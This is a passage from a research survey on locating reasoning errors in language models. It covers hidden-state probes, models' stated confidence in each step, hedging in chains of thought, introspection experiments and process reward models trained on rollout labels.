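The probe has to be tested on problems that weren't in its training data. If some solutions to the clinic problem are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can score well just by recognising the problem. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried splitting their data by solution in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, and 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with a training solution. They split by problem for their main results.

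A probe can also predict success from a state's position in the chain of thought, if later states succeed more often than earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe could learn only each position's success rate. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by 0.263 for a Qwen model and 0.284 for a Llama model.

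### Intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, express doubt about it, and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They started a new chunk of the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged chunks until each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answers and compared them with the correct one. The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.

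The probes worked well on new problems from the same dataset. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems, the AUROC was over 0.9. Across six models and four datasets, the calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

Before an answer appeared, the hidden states already contained some information about whether it would be correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition problems, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk of reasoning. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10% lower at the halfway point, and 5% lower just before the end. When the researchers stopped the reasoning once a probe rated an answer as very likely correct, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

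These probes score answers to the whole problem, so they don't identify faulty steps. They also transferred unevenly to other datasets. The table shows the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic contains logic questions.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
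| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers about as well as one trained on AIME, but its probabilities were far off. A probe trained on school arithmetic performed close to chance on logic.

### Individual steps

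A probe needs a label for each step it learns to judge. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) got these labels for *ReProbe* by having a language model judge every step of about 32,000 solutions to math problems, given the correct answers. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that had written the solution. Their probe is a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is larger when a score ranks wrong steps ahead of right ones. Random guessing gets an area about equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so the two columns have different baselines.

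| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Best score from token probabilities or samples | 0.182 | 0.418 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe, steps labelled by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Probe, steps labelled by the model itself | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The probes did far better than token probabilities and sampling, and about as well as step judges with hundreds of times as many parameters. They also worked on planning and general questions, although all their training problems came from mathematics. This is the best evidence here that activations contain information about the correctness of steps. But each score pools all the steps in a dataset, so a probe could raise its score by giving low ratings to every step of a hard problem.

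Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the first error in a solution by treating the hidden states of successive steps as a path and looking for a sudden departure from the path that correct reasoning usually takes. One version of their detector works only on solutions with labels showing which steps are correct. A second version learns to imitate the first from hidden states alone. Both beat the competing methods on familiar data, but the second version's performance fell sharply on new models and datasets. They also note that no such method is guaranteed to find an error whose hidden states look the same as those of correct reasoning.

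### Predicting failure from the first step

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim that models detect their own errors from the start. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer was correct, using one attempt at each of 100 competition problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state of the first step alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840, 89 solutions). For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.686.

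A classifier given only the words of the first step reached 0.590, and the researchers conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. The comparison doesn't give that conclusion much support, because the classifier worked from word frequencies and couldn't follow an argument. "1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year" contains no suspicious words, but a careful reader would still see the mistake. The paper also gives the sample size as 89 in one table and 200 in another, so it is unclear whether both classifiers were given the same solutions.

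*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was also in the written reasoning.

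### Problem difficulty as a rival explanation

A probe can predict failure without detecting any error, simply by recognising hard problems. AUROC compares every right attempt with every wrong one, and some of these pairs come from the same problem while others don't. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall figure as a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

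Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard one and gets one right. This gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. A score that depends only on the problem, and is higher for the easy one, ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Its AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each problem. In a study with one attempt per problem, λ is 0, so a high AUROC may reflect only problem difficulty.

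Bulut shows that a problem's difficulty alone can predict whether a solution will succeed. For 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed an earlier experiment with a probe that reads the hidden states after only four tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, which is no better than chance. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better after 32 tokens (0.556), but most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems.

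These tests cover early positions in small models' math solutions. Bulut doesn't extend the conclusion to the intermediate answers that Zhang and colleagues studied, but predicts that the same controls would substantially reduce their results.

Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, but only for whole solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.55 standard deviations higher for the wrong attempts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the 0.953 that the probe reached across problems. For the DeepSeek model, the wrong attempts had the lower average score, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. The first-step result was not checked this way, so it could come from problem difficulty alone.

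Difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's scores, however. In Kirin's experiments, the probe was tested on 73 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. The same test was inconclusive on school arithmetic and on another version of the model.

### Finding the step that goes wrong

A probe that detects an error may still fail to predict whether it will affect the final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and compared each problem with its clean version, so that differences in difficulty could not explain the probe's results. In all five model variants, a probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error that were missing from the probe's training data.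 But the same probe performed at chance (0.47 to 0.53) when predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

The labels recorded only that an earlier result was wrong, not which one. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than a model's own. If a researcher writes that February 1900 had 29 days, the number may conflict with the 28 that the model would have computed, but there may be no such conflict when the model makes the mistake itself.

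Subhnil and colleagues studied errors that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made themselves when solving hard mathematics problems. They ran rollouts from many points in each wrong solution and sorted the failures into three types. The last two columns show how often a probe trained on final answers missed each type. A failure counts as missed if, at the end of the solution, the probe still estimated at least a 50% chance that the answer was right.

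| Type of failure | Success of rollouts | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | At most 10% from every point, including the problem alone | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed solution | Above 10% at first, at most 10% from some step onward | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Still above 10% at the last point tested | 49% | 47% |

Trying again may fix a near miss or a derailed solution, but is unlikely to help with a capability gap. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly higher than the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text.

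The decisive step in a derailed solution is the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10%. It may not be the step that contains the mistake. In the clinic problem with boxes of 90, suppose 75% of rollouts succeed after step 1, none after step 2, 25% after step 3, and none after steps 4 and 5. The mistake is in step 2, but the decisive step is step 4, because the model could still recover after step 3.

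The researchers trained probes on three kinds of label: whether the final answer was correct, the success rate of rollouts, and the position of the decisive step. For the 4B model, the probe trained on the decisive step's position came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always picked a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length did so in 46.9% of cases, and the probe didn't outperform it in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the figures were 42.9% for a probe trained on rollout success rates and 50.3% for the rule.

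The hidden states may still contain the information. An average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. The labels came from only 4 to 16 rollouts at each point, and because of an extraction error, many hidden states came from earlier in the text than intended. Still, the tested probes would be of little use for directing a reader to the decisive step.

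### Acting on the signal

If a model's activations contain a warning, changing them or acting on the warning might improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. The largest gain was four percentage points, for a 7B model, and the same setting cost the 3B model six.
- **Selection.** They chose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12. This gave the 3B model an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
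- **Retrying.** Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Asking it to revise only wrong answers gained one point.
- **Patching.** They mixed hidden states from a correct attempt into a new one. An equal mix reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal reflects how the reasoning is going but doesn't control it, though the experiments support a more limited conclusion. Hidden states from another text can disrupt a model whatever information they contain, so the collapse after patching is weak evidence about the error signal. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The selection and retrying experiments test whether the probe is useful, not whether the signal affects the reasoning.

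Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that having the model recompute the result before the current step reduced the probe's alarms from 96–100% of cases to 32–39%, without a matching improvement in accuracy.

A probe can still help by choosing among possible next steps. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) trained a predictor on pairs of true and false next steps. It reads the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that best separated the two. At each step the model generates several continuations, and the method keeps the one with the highest average of the predictor's confidence and the token probability. For example, if "February had 29 days" had a probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.3, it would score 0.6. The method would instead keep "February had 28 days" if that had a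 probability of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, for a score of 0.7.

Across five text datasets, this raised LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy from 49.6% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 53.3%. A majority vote reached 52.7%, and search with a process reward model reached 51.2%. For a DeepSeek-R1 model, the advantage over the process reward model almost disappeared (77.6% against 77.5%). Choosing continuations at random did much worse, so the scores contributed to the gains. The researchers tested the predictor's calibration only on final answers, so its confidence in a step may not be a reliable probability.

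### Does the model know what a probe can read?

Several of these papers' titles refer to what models know or are aware of. This wording is most justified when a simple probe works on new problems and new kinds of error, as it did for the planted mistakes. If a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, later layers of the model could in principle use it too.

But a probe learns from labels that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model's activations represent only that a problem involves a century year, and the model usually gets such problems wrong. A probe can learn from the labels to treat that representation as a sign of error. The information that the model is often wrong on these problems would then be in the probe, not in the model.

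An experiment by Subhnil and colleagues shows that confidence readings can depend heavily on the probe. With the 8B model, a probe trained on final answers assigned higher confidence to a derailed solution than to a near miss in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained partly on rollouts, did so in only 40%. Both probes read the same layers, but they differed in more than their labels. It is hard to tell which ranking reflects the model's own confidence, or whether the model has such a ranking at all.

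A stricter test is whether the model uses the information. Zhang and colleagues found that models kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer that a probe rated as very likely correct, and conclude that the models encode correctness but don't use that information. Kirin is more cautious, and says the experiments don't show that the model has access to what the probe reads. A developer can use a good probe even if the model can't access that information. But before saying the model knows a step is doubtful, we would want evidence that the doubt changes what it does next, or that it can report the doubt when asked.

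## Asking models how sure they are of each step

The most direct way to find out which steps a model is unsure about is to ask it. Researchers can request a confidence score after every step, or they can look at the hedges the model writes unprompted, such as "probably", "wait" and "let me double-check". Both are ordinary text, so researchers can get them from closed models, and users can read them without special tools.

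To get the numbers, Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used a prompt that comes down to this:

> Work through the problem in numbered steps. After each one, give two percentages: how sure you are that this step alone is right, and how sure you are that everything up to here is right.

In the clinic problem, a model might follow the leap-year line with "Step confidence: 95%" and "On-track: 95%", where the on-track figure is its confidence that all the steps so far are right. The two figures should differ at step 3. A model that doubted the leap year could be 99% sure that 62 + 29 = 91 but only 60% sure that everything up to that point was right.

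With other prompts, the model gives a confidence number for each step. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, summarise their prompt as "Break down the problem into multiple steps, each with your confidence." They tried it on four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The models' confidence in their final answers was no better calibrated than with a prompt for only an answer and a confidence. Mei and colleagues did not score the models' confidence in each step, which Theron set out to do.

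### Confidence at the first mistake

Theron tested four open, non-reasoning models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of several hundred problems in school arithmetic and medium-level competition mathematics eight times. Theron kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, so that a mistake didn't just mean the problem was too hard for it. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first wrong step in each solution. It could see the reference solution but not the confidence figures. It picked the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions that people had already labelled.

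| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a mistake | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Average step confidence at the first mistake | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence at the first mistake | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence in solutions with no mistake | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistakes at which on-track confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
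| AUROC of on-track confidence, all steps | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| AUROC of on-track confidence, steps at the same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The AUROC figures count every step from the first mistake onward as wrong. This is the right label for the on-track figure, but it also means that late steps are labeled wrong more often than early ones. A rule that assigned each step lower confidence than the one before would have had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, well above that of any model. Theron therefore also compared steps only with others at the same position, and Llama's lead over the other models mostly disappeared.

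Llama's on-track confidence gave a little information about where its mistakes were. It fell by 1.23 points more at a mistake than at a sound step at the same position in the same problem. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to use for finding errors. Drops of 10 points or more occurred at only 9% of mistakes, and about half as often at sound steps.

Asking for two numbers, one for confidence in the current step and one for confidence that the reasoning was still on track, gained very little. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be only 77% sure of all five. The models hardly lowered their on-track figure in this way. At the first mistake, it was on average within half a point of their step figure, and Qwen's was 9.2 points higher than its step figures implied.

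### Comparing a model's reports with other scorers

Chance-level confidence reports would be less surprising if the mistakes were impossible to spot. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) compared a model's own confidence with several other scores for the same work. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 (2024) on two tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model wrote a formula at each step and sent it to a calculator. For CoQA, it answered a series of questions about a passage, and each answer counted as a step. GPT-5 labelled the steps by comparing them with reference answers. In a manual check of 100 samples from each dataset, more than 96% of the labels were correct.

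| Source of the confidence score (AUROC) | GSM8K, whole solution | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole conversation | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, prompted as a judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as a judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
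| Llama-3.2-11B, trained to score answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

The last row shows a regression model, which the researchers made by replacing the part of Llama that generates text with one that outputs a score, then training it on labelled examples. Its AUROC of 0.907 on GSM8K means most of the errors were detectable from the text. The model's own statements of confidence had an AUROC of only 0.546, so they were almost no help in finding the errors. No threshold on these statements caught more than 10% of the errors without flagging everything, so about nine errors in ten came with the highest confidence the model gave.

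The model did worst on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which happened in 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases. In one, it assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, although the problem never gave their ages. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of the ages. When the model stated its confidence in each step, it flagged none of the 60 cases, and when it stated its confidence in the whole solution, it flagged 5%. The trained scorer flagged 60% when it rated each step and 37% when it rated the whole solution. Asking about steps ought to help most in these cases, because confidence in a correct final answer doesn't reveal faulty reasoning.

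The exact figures are hard to interpret, partly because Mavi and colleagues don't make clear whether the by-step AUROC ranks individual steps or ranks whole solutions by their least confident step. Fine-tuning on finished solutions may also have damaged the model's ability to comment on its work, but Theron's models had no such fine-tuning and their reports were about as weak.

### Why nearly every number is high

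Part of the explanation is that models use so few different confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from each of three small models, with a stated confidence for each answer. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and those for wrong answers were concentrated at the same few high values as those for right answers.

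Tied confidence scores alone limit how well a model's confidence can rank steps. Suppose a model assigns 100% confidence to 90% of its right steps and 80% of its wrong ones, and 95% confidence to the rest. Right steps then get higher confidence on average, but in 74% of pairs of one right and one wrong step, both have the same score, and the AUROC is only 0.55.

A different scale doesn't necessarily help. In the experiments with planted arithmetic errors, Goel and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence in a fixed format. The models gave only two ratings, one near each end of the scale, and answers with the high rating were wrong about as often as answers with the low one. The researchers call this "knowing but not saying" because their probe detected the planted errors. However, the probe was no better than the ratings at predicting which answers would be wrong.

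Stated confidence also responds too little to difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tests, and most of the models were underconfident on some easy tests. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that accuracy changes a great deal with difficulty, while confidence changes only a little. If the same holds within a solution, models will be most overconfident on the hardest steps, where readers most need an accurate estimate.

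One might hope that a model becomes a better judge of an answer by reasoning about it for longer. The evidence is mixed, and it all concerns final answers:

- Mei and colleagues looked at questions that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong however much they reasoned. From the lowest to the highest setting, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.
- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving. On logic problems, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.767 before to 0.695 after.
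- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-5, whose Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high.

More recent models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering. GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings covered more of the scale. This test also measured confidence in final answers, not individual steps. There seem to be no published step-level tests of current frontier models, and results from models with 7 to 15 billion parameters shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. A stronger model could be much better at noticing a doubtful step, or it could make fewer mistakes but be just as sure of the ones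 it makes.

### What a low number does to the rest of the solution

Theron also cut faulty solutions off right after the first mistake, set both confidence figures by hand to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. It did the same after sound steps in correct solutions. The table shows how many continuations ended with the right answer.

| Model | After a mistake, 95% written in | After a mistake, 10% written in | After a sound step, 95% written in | After a sound step, 10% written in | Break-even precision |
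|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

The models do act on a low confidence figure when it appears in their reasoning. Phi-4, which almost never lowered its own confidence, recovered from about a quarter of its mistakes when Theron lowered it for them. The effect grew when the prompt told the model to re-examine its steps whenever the on-track figure was below 50%, with Phi-4 recovering in 38.5% of cases and Llama in 32.5%. Both rates are close to those the models reached after the sentence "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error" (with the right step number), even though a figure of 10% doesn't identify what is wrong.

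The low number did harm after sound steps, because the models abandoned reasoning that was correct. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama kept only 53.4% of its good solutions, compared with 76.2% when the number was 95%. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged steps that would have to be wrong for flagging to pay off:

break-even precision = loss on sound steps ÷ (gain on mistakes + loss on sound steps)

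For Llama, this is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. A model's own confidence is far from good enough to supply such flags, so Theron suggests using an outside judge. The judge would need a low false-alarm rate on every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution whose first error is at step six has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

### Hedging in the reasoning itself

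Hedges might be more informative than numbers, since a model writes them at the point where it is working on the step. Gani and colleagues studied them in seven models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, law, short mystery-like stories and expert questions from many fields, though only two of the models did all five. For each step, they took the decisiveness of the wording, D, and an internal signal of confidence, C, both between 0 and 1. The step's faithfulness is

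F = 1 − |D − C|

If a judge model rates "1900 was probably a leap year" at 0.7 and the internal signal is 0.9, the faithfulness score is 0.8. For DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, the two models tested on every dataset, average scores were between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the internal signal.

These scores are misleadingly high, because a model can score well by hedging about the right amount overall, even if it hedges on the wrong steps. For example, if three steps have internal signals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their wording is rated 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average faithfulness is 0.87, even though the model hedged most on the step it was surest of. The correlations across steps are a better measure of whether models can tell which steps they are unsure about, and they were weak for two of the three signals and only moderate for the third.

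The score also depends on which signal counts as the model's real confidence. In a legal problem that QwQ-32B answered correctly, the wording had an average decisiveness of 0.565. The model's average confidence was 0.676 when measured by token probabilities, 0.726 by the signal that also uses hidden states, and 0.880 by resampling. Its caution was therefore quite faithful to the token probabilities but far too strong for the resampling confidence. Resampling can also give a wrong answer more confidence than a right one. When asked where a character in a story would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer in three steps with a resampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered the same question correctly in 147 steps with a resampling confidence of 0.535.

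Training on long reasoning texts can produce hedges that have little to do with any of these signals, as the earlier comparison of two Llama models showed. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. After the training, its typical reasoning was about ten times as long, and its decisiveness fell from 0.959 to 0.584. The hidden-state signal rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.925, while the token-probability signal fell only from 0.909 to 0.822. The model probably learned to write "wait" and "let me check" from texts in which such phrases are common. A reader would see doubt at many steps where the model was about as sure as before.

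Gani and colleagues tried to fix this with prompts. One asked the model to express its uncertainty in the reasoning "based solely on your OWN perception". Another told the model it had "high metacognitive sensitivity" and listed phrases with probabilities, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). Earlier work had found that this second prompt helped models without reasoning training. In this study, average faithfulness, or how well the models' hedges tracked their confidence, barely changed under any of the three signals. The prompts did change how the models reasoned, and accuracy often rose. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on competition mathematics, it went from 62.8% to 77.2% with the two prompts combined.

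These results don't show whether hedged steps are wrong more often, because Gani and colleagues compared wording with internal signals and didn't have data on whether each step was correct. Those signals don't reliably predict errors, so a hedge could match them poorly and still be a useful warning.

### Does a model know its own doubt better than a reader does?

A model's activations contain information that its text leaves out. If the model uses that information when it reports how sure it is of each step, its reports should be more accurate than the judgments of an equally capable reader who sees only the text. If they aren't, there is little reason to ask the model that wrote the solution rather than another model.

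The results from Mavi and colleagues don't suggest that a model has an advantage in judging steps it wrote itself. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B that wrote the solutions had a by-step AUROC of 0.546, while the original model, reading them as a judge, had 0.676. The two scored about the same on CoQA. The comparison is confounded because only the writer was fine-tuned.

Mei and colleagues gave o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet their own reasoning to review in a fresh session. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. Average calibration got slightly worse with a neutral prompt, and the improvement came with prompts that told the model to look for flaws. Such prompts may just lower confidence in every answer, which improves an overconfident model's calibration even if confidence in right and wrong answers falls by the same amount.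 The effect on AUROC would help show whether the review helps a model find its mistakes.

Theron notes that the step-level results lack this kind of review as a control. Perhaps a model that has just written a step is biased towards continuing as if it were true, in which case the same model should do better as a fresh reader. Perhaps models of this size can't check the mathematics at all. Or perhaps the doubt exists internally but isn't reflected in the percentage the model gives. Theron's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

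Asking a model how sure it is of each step assumes that it can, at least sometimes, report on its internal states. Some experiments suggest that it can. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models can predict their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer can, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Lindsey (2026) altered models' activations directly by adding a pattern that represents a concept. The models could sometimes report the change, although the text they had read gave no hint of it.

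Zou and colleagues also describe sceptical readings of such results. Singh and colleagues argue that the model may just be detecting that something is abnormal, without representing its own state as its own. Hahami and colleagues showed that asking the model a yes-or-no question about whether anything has changed is a poor test, because the alteration can make it more likely to answer yes to any question.

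Zou and colleagues designed their own task with these objections in mind. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept's pattern to the activations at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the altered word or "none". Only its first token counts, so it can't pick up clues from what it has already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

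| Model | Altered position named correctly | "None" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

When the researchers added random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below chance, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The choice of concepts favored the models, though, since Zou and colleagues had picked the 300 that each model located best.

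They then traced how the models produced these answers. One or two attention heads in a later layer, the router heads, largely determined which position the model named. A separate group of 32 heads in the middle layers, the gate heads, influenced whether it named any position at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. So information about where something happened can be present where these models form an answer without appearing in the answer.

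Nobody has shown that the uniform 95% and 100% after each step are also a default that some gate fails to override. In the experiment, researchers inserted a strong pattern unrelated to doubt at a known place and told the model to look for it. Any doubt the model had about whether 1900 was a leap year would be much less conspicuous. And a model that has learned the rule without its exception may have no doubt about that step, so even with perfect introspection it would report that it was sure.

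## Process reward models as judges of each step

A second model can sometimes spot a mistake that the first model makes with full confidence. A process reward model is a language model trained to find such mistakes. It reads a problem and a solution, and scores each step between 0 and 1.

Gadetsky and colleagues build their process reward model by placing a special marker after every step of a solution. At each marker, a small added network converts the model's hidden state into a probability that the step is correct. The model can score all the steps in a single pass because each hidden state depends only on the problem and the text up to that point, and the model doesn't generate any text.

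The scores also imply a probability for each possible position of the first error. If r₁ is the score of step 1, r₂ the score of step 2, and so on, then

P(first error at step j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

Suppose the five steps of the clinic solution score 0.98, 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The probability that step 2 is the first error is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the probability of no error is 0.21. Training adjusts the network to make the labelled position more probable.

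Developers use process reward models to choose among complete solutions, decide which partial solutions to continue, and reward good steps when training a reasoning model.

### Labels from people and from rollouts

For PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, human annotators marked the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems as 1, 0 or −1. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on this dataset in *ProcessBench* and counted only −1 as an error.

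Such labels are expensive, and the annotators have to understand the mathematics. Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, used rollouts instead. A model finishes the solution several times, continuing from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often these attempts reach the correct answer. The method requires a known answer to every problem, but nobody has to read the steps.

Zheng and colleagues see two weaknesses in these labels. The labels depend on the model that generates the rollouts, so they may not suit steps that another model wrote. Solutions also often reach the right answer despite a bad step. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found an error in 3.5% of those to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH). The shares were 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two collections of olympiad-level problems.

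### What six successful rollouts out of eight show

In the clinic problem with boxes of 90, the false leap-year step leads to 13 boxes instead of 12. Suppose a model generates eight rollouts from the prefix that ends with this step. In six of them, it applies the exception for century years, corrects the error and reaches 12. The step's label is then 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, although the step is false. A weaker model that never corrected the error would give the same step a label of 0.

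So 0.75 estimates how likely this model is to succeed from this prefix, and only roughly. If the true success rate is 0.75, there is only a 31% chance that exactly six of eight rollouts will succeed. There is a 10% chance that all eight will, and an 11% chance that four or fewer will. A prefix with a 50% chance of success will still produce six or more successes about one time in seven. Six successes in eight rollouts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.97, and 12 successes in 16 narrow it only to 0.48 to 0.93.

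*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* deals with this noise by training the judge to give two numbers. The first, μ, is the usual score, an estimate of the prefix success probability. The second, κ, is the concentration, which measures how tightly the judge's belief is gathered around that estimate. Together they define a curve over all possible success rates (a Beta distribution), whose standard deviation is

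σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

A score of 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.19 if κ is 4, and 0.04 if κ is 99.

Training rewards the judge for assigning a high probability to the observed number of successes, rather than for matching the success ratio. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed. A prediction concentrated tightly around a success rate of 0.95 gives this result a probability of 5%. One concentrated tightly around 0.75 gives it 31%, and one that treats every rate as equally likely gives it 11%. A spread-out prediction is therefore penalized less than a confident wrong one but more than a confident right one. An additional penalty discourages high concentration when μ is far from the observed ratio.

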